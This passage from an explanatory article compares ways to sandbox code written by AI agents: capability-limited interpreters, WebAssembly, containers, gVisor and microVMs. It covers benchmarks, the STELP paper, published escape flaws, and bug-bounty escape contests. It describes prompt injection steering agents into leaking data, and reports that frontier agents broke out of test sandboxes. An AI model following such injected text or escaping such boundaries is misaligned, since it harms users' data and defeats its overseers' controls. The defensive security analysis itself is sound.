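After a breach, the attacker controls the worker, including its interpreter, so the interpreter's time checks are no longer reliable. The host can still kill the worker from outside, but the host's decoder becomes the next target, so the host should not accept pickled data.

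### Starting with no powers

The email script did its damage through a function that the host had given it, so the obvious remedy is to give such code less access. *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox* (Lovell, 2026) distinguishes *execution isolation*, which keeps code from compromising the machine it runs on, from *capability isolation*, which limits the data and actions that code can use. The email script did not have to exploit a flaw in execution isolation.

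Lovell, who works at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, describes the company's code interpreter. It runs JavaScript in QuickJS, a small engine compiled to WebAssembly. A script can use variables, functions and loops, but it can't read files, send network requests or install packages unless the developer connects a function for that purpose. One such function starts other agents, and LangChain limits how many a script can start in one call and how many can run at once.

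A container or virtual machine normally starts with a file system and a shell, and the developer removes what the script should not have. This approach differs most from the interpreter's when the developer forgets something. A script in the container then keeps a power that nobody meant to give it, whereas a script in the interpreter lacks one it needs and fails with an error, so the developer finds out.

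Monty also gives scripts no direct access to files or the network, because its interpreter contains no code for opening either. When a script requests a file, the interpreter pauses and passes a description of the request to the host, which decides what to do. By default, a script gets only the time and some random numbers from outside, and the host can replace both with fixed values. Pydantic calls the clock a weak capability, because a script can use it to measure how long operations take.

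Every function the host adds becomes part of the *attack surface*, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. Pydantic guarantees that a script can reach only what the host gives it, but not that what the host gives it is safe. If a host function reads any path the script passes to it, the script can read every file the host can.

Pydantic's documentation has an example in which the host gives a script a bank account. The script may call the account's `withdraw` method but not `close`:

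```python
def withdraw(self, amount: float) -> float:
    self.balance -= amount
    return self.balance
```

Monty enforces the list of permitted methods, but `withdraw` doesn't check the amount. A script could take out more than the account holds, or call `withdraw(-1000)` and add 1,000 to the balance. The example is only meant to show how permissions work, but a developer who exposes an existing method could easily make the same mistake, since nobody wrote that method with hostile callers in mind. Two lines at the top would fix it, and they would also reject NaN:

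```python
if not 0 < amount <= self.balance:
    raise ValueError("amount must be above 0 and within the balance")
```

The script also shouldn't be able to choose whose data the function returns. With `get_orders(customer_id)`, it can request any customer's orders. It is safer for the host to take the customer's identity from the login.

Functions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Lovell's example is an agent that plans a wedding. It reads contracts, guests' replies and the family group chat, and it can email vendors and approve a deposit. One hostile reply from a guest could make it read the private budget and send a vendor "approved" changes. Lovell cites Meta's "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of the following until someone solves prompt injection:

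- access to sensitive data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

The sales agent already has the first two, because customers write some of the text in the orders. `send_email` adds the third. The developer could omit the comment column from the output of `get_orders()`, or replace `send_email(to, text)` with a function that can email only the sales manager.

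The rule works better against data theft than against harmful actions. An agent that reads customers' messages and issues refunds complies with the rule if it sees no sensitive data, but a persuasive message could still get it to issue an undeserved refund. The refund function therefore needs its own cap or a person's approval.

Approval may take days, and the host can't keep a worker waiting that long. LangChain saves the interpreter's entire memory mid-call and restores it when the answer arrives. Monty can do the same with a saved state of a few kilobytes. But someone who can change the saved state can make the restored session request calls to host functions. Pydantic therefore tells hosts to verify a signature before they load a saved state from an untrusted channel. A checksum stored next to the state would not help, because the attacker could calculate a new one.

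### Six kinds of isolation

Limiting which functions a script can call is useful only if the script has no other way out of the sandbox. Hosts can choose between several kinds of isolation, and each depends on different software being free of flaws.

| Isolation | What must be free of flaws | What an escape reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python | the checks on each operation, and every module and function that the script may use | the Python process, often the host's own |
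| Purpose-built interpreter | the interpreter, including its memory management | the worker process, with the application's rights on the machine |
| WebAssembly | the runtime, its compiler and the functions connected to it | the process that contains the runtime |
| Container | the kernel it shares with the host, the container software and its settings | the machine that runs the container |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel and, behind it, the parts of the host's kernel that it uses | the machine that runs gVisor |
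| Small virtual machine | the hypervisor, the simulated devices and the processor | the machine that runs the hypervisor |

*Restricted Python* uses the standard interpreter and checks what the script does with it. The local executor in smolagents works this way. Python objects hold references to their classes, modules and functions, so a harmless object can lead to a powerful one, and the checks have to cover every such path. A purpose-built interpreter like Monty avoids this because the powerful objects don't exist in it. But it has to implement the language from scratch, and a memory fault in the new code can give an attacker control of the whole worker.

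WebAssembly adds a layer below the interpreter. The program gets its own block of memory and can't address anything outside it. QuickJS is written in C, where memory faults are common, but a fault in QuickJS damages only that block. Even an attacker who took over the engine could call only the functions that the host had connected. These protections depend on the compiler, because if it left out one of the checks that keep memory accesses inside the block, a script could read the host's memory.

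A container runs a script directly on the host's kernel, which hides other processes and files from it. The script may be able to escape through a flaw in any part of the kernel it can reach. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the host's kernel. It handles most of the script's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel, so an attacker would normally have to break gVisor and then find another flaw in the host. gVisor slows scripts that open many small files more than scripts that mostly calculate, which lose little speed.

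A small virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. An attacker who controls that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machine) and the simulated disk and network card. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, simulates only a handful of devices to leave fewer places to attack.

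The stronger boundaries also run more of the programs that agents write. A container or virtual machine can run standard Python with any library. Python compiled to WebAssembly runs most scripts, but libraries with parts written in C need a special build. Monty has a limited standard library and no third-party packages, according to Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives*. It suits a script that averages a few thousand orders, but not an agent that relies on a data-science library.

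### What the boundaries cost

Pydantic measured how long it takes to get a sandbox and then run ten short commands in it. These are the vendor's own figures, rounded, in milliseconds.

| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, worker pool already open | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Pydantic's commercial Monty server | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Python in WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | 16 | 180 | 200 |
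| Local Docker container | 195 | 700 | 900 |
| Sandboxing service (Daytona) | 1,500 | 400 | 1,900 |

Pydantic states that the method favours Monty in two ways. Monty takes a worker from an existing pool, while the last three start from nothing. Monty needs about 5 milliseconds if it also has to create the pool.

The larger difference is in the ten-command test. Monty keeps its variables between commands, but the WebAssembly, Docker and service set-ups don't, so the test repeats all the earlier commands each time and executes 55 in total. It also starts Python afresh for each of the ten. Ordinary Python processes with no sandbox took about 180 milliseconds for the same work, so the WebAssembly figure is mostly the time taken to start Python. A host that kept one Python process running inside a ready container would avoid most of this, but Pydantic did not measure that arrangement.

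Most of the sandbox creation times are single measurements on one Mac. The time for the Daytona service was measured from London and includes running the first command. Daytona advertises creation in less than 90 milliseconds, which Pydantic could not reproduce. In a later check, the network accounted for at most about 200 of the 1,500 milliseconds.

For a single user, the speed gap may not matter much. Docker's 900 milliseconds work out to 90 milliseconds per command, and a model usually takes seconds to write each command. Memory may matter more to a company with many users. A Monty worker needs about 2 MB plus whatever the script uses, so one machine can hold hundreds of workers.

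### Checking each statement before it runs

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, describe a more elaborate form of restricted Python, developed at the bank Capital One. The developer first writes a configuration that lists the permitted parts of the Python language, packages, built-in functions and tools. It can also limit how deeply loops may nest. STELP then handles a script as follows:

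1. It parses the script into a syntax tree and rejects it if the tree contains a forbidden element.
2. It goes through the tree and executes one statement at a time, using its own function for each kind of element. These functions check the configuration again and keep track of the variables.
3. It sends tool calls through a separate proxy service, with a time limit and automatic retries.
4. If the script fails, a second language model turns the technical details into advice for the model that wrote it.

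The second step catches what the first can't determine from the text alone, such as a loop that never ends. But it also means part of a script may run before STELP stops it. In one example from the paper, a script searches Wikipedia, adds an entry to a database and tries to open a network connection on the last line. STELP blocks that line, but the entry is already in the database. The automatic retries can also repeat a tool call that has already taken effect.

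To test STELP, Shinde and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B insert weaknesses into the HumanEval solutions, and people checked the results. This produced 470 unsafe programs alongside the 164 originals. STELP blocked all the unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones, wrongly blocking about three. CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches code for known insecure patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

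A perfect score is less surprising because Shinde and colleagues wrote the configuration by hand to permit only what the safe programs needed, then tuned it slightly. HumanEval solutions are short functions that need few packages and no files, so the configuration excluded nearly everything an attacker would want. Most of the blocked programs had called a function or imported a package that it did not permit. An agent that analyses sales data would need a more permissive configuration, which they did not test.

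The unsafe programs were also model-written examples of known weaknesses, not attempts to get around STELP's rules. Some contain ordinary mistakes, such as a file left open or a list index out of range. None of the 12 categories covers the misuse of a permitted tool, so the score doesn't show how STELP would handle a script like the one that emailed the customer list.

The extra checking usually adds little time. Across 262 programs, STELP took a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93 milliseconds longer than ordinary Python. The worst case took 520 milliseconds longer, and loops were among the slowest constructs. On a different selection of 361 programs that used only permitted features, STELP always produced the right output.

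The feedback worked well for honest agents. With it, the code-writing model made 90.2% of the programs acceptable in fewer than two retries, while 8% took more than ten. An agent under an attacker's influence would get the same feedback.

### How sandboxes have failed

Restricted Python has had publicly reported security failures. GitHub's advisory, reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database as *GHSA-6V92-R5MX-H5FX* (2025), describes an escape from the local executor in smolagents 1.14.0. Some of the modules and functions that the executor permitted let an attacker run any code on the host. GitLab lists 1.17.0 as the fixed version. *CVE-2025-9959 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a second flaw, in which the executor did not fully check Python's special attributes, whose names start and end with two underscores. To exploit it, an attacker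 first had to use prompt injection to trick the agent into writing the malicious code.

Both flaws let something permitted lead to something forbidden. A developer can fix each one by closing the path, but can't easily prove that no other path exists. STELP depends on the same kind of list.

Pydantic had a similar problem with an earlier tool, mcp-run-python, which ran Python compiled to WebAssembly inside a JavaScript program. According to OSV's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026), the tool left open a bridge between Python and JavaScript, which a script could use to change the surrounding program and even replace the server's tools with altered ones. Perfect WebAssembly isolation would not have prevented this, because the tool itself gave scripts the bridge. Overly broad network permissions also let scripts contact services on the host machine, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026). The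 maintainers have archived the project and are unlikely to repair the bridge, so the OSV advisory tells users to stop using the tool.

Monty's worst known failure was in the interpreter's own memory management. Pydantic invited people to break out of the sandbox and read a secret, and received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses. The first researcher to escape did so in less than 48 hours and received $5,000. A second researcher received $300 for finding a weakness in the contest's virtual file system that did not expose the secret.

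The escape was a *use after free*, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Monty's clean-up of unused objects sometimes released an object that was still in use. Pydantic wrote Monty in Rust, which normally prevents a program from using released memory, but programmers can mark sections of code as *unsafe* and take responsibility for memory safety themselves. One unsafe section relied on the clean-up being correct. Pydantic believes that without that section, the fault would almost certainly have caused only crashes or wrong results. Pydantic fixed the clean-up in version 0.0.16 and rechecked the other unsafe sections.

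The secret in the contest was an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts and that often holds passwords. Pydantic later moved Monty into worker processes, which now start without the host's environment variables, so an attacker who took over a worker would not find such a secret there.

A skilled attacker needed less than two days to escape. This is more informative than the number of attacks, which Pydantic considers a good sign because more than a million of them turned up a single escape. That number is weak evidence, since many of the attacks may have been trivial or repeated. The second round, which started at the end of May 2026, is better evidence in Monty's favour. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped, although participants reported crashes and problems with resource limits. Even a contest with no escapes can't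 show that no flaws are left. A third round in August offered up to $20,000 and also paid for escapes from a shared directory.

Containers and virtual machines have failed too. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues found that language models could break out of containers with deliberately added weaknesses, but all the successful escapes relied on known misconfigurations or published flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. At a hacking contest in 2025, one team escaped from VirtualBox, which runs full-size virtual machines, and another exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's container software, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) and its results for the third day. In 2026, agents being tested at several AI laboratories got past their intended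 boundaries and reached real systems, according to Morris's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*.

### Is a small interpreter enough?

The argument for a small interpreter is that it gives an attacker less to work with. Pydantic compares the usual approach, locking down a complete machine, to whack-a-mole, because each operating system has different controls and each restriction can be set up wrongly. An interpreter with no code for network access can't have a badly configured network. Lovell similarly argues that a script that only coordinates other agents doesn't need a whole computer, and that WebAssembly provides a hard boundary without one.

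The opposing argument is that a flaw in the interpreter could expose the host machine. Prefect, a software company that uses Monty and helped pay for the second round of the contest, describes the risk in Pydantic's announcement of that round: "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise." At the time, Monty ran inside the application's process. A separate worker process reduces the damage from a crash, but it still runs on the application's machine with the application's rights. Pydantic's comparison rates Monty's security as "strict" and Docker's as only "good", even though an escape from either one reaches the same machine in the set-ups Pydantic measured.

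Pydantic's product decisions support the second view. Its commercial server runs the Monty workers in a container separate from the application, so an attacker who escapes the interpreter still has no access to the application's data and needs a second flaw to get further. If an attacker had a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in the interpreter in a given year and a 5% chance of finding one in the container (both numbers are invented), the chance of finding both would be 0.5% if the two are independent. The true chances are unknown, but two different boundaries are unlikely to share a flaw.

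This second boundary can add much less than Docker's 195 milliseconds per script, because the host can keep one container running and start Monty workers inside it. The commercial server does this, and Pydantic measured about 2 milliseconds for a new sandbox with all the parts on one machine. But several sessions may share the container, so an attacker who escaped from one worker might be able to reach the others. If the customers don't trust each other, each needs a separate container or virtual machine.

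Reusing workers creates a similar risk, even if the attacker never escapes the worker process. An attacker who has taken over a worker can see data from the sessions it serves later. When callers don't trust each other, Pydantic advises replacing the worker after every session, which means starting a new process for each session.

The interpreter alone seems adequate when the main danger is an honest mistake, for example when a developer's agent works on the developer's own figures and reads no text from strangers. It isn't adequate for the sales agent, because the orders contain text from customers and the host has the database password. A flaw like the one in the first contest could expose that password. Running the interpreter in a container on another machine would keep the password out of reach and add a few milliseconds per session. The container would not stop the script that emailed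 the customer list, because the host accepted the script's request to send the email.
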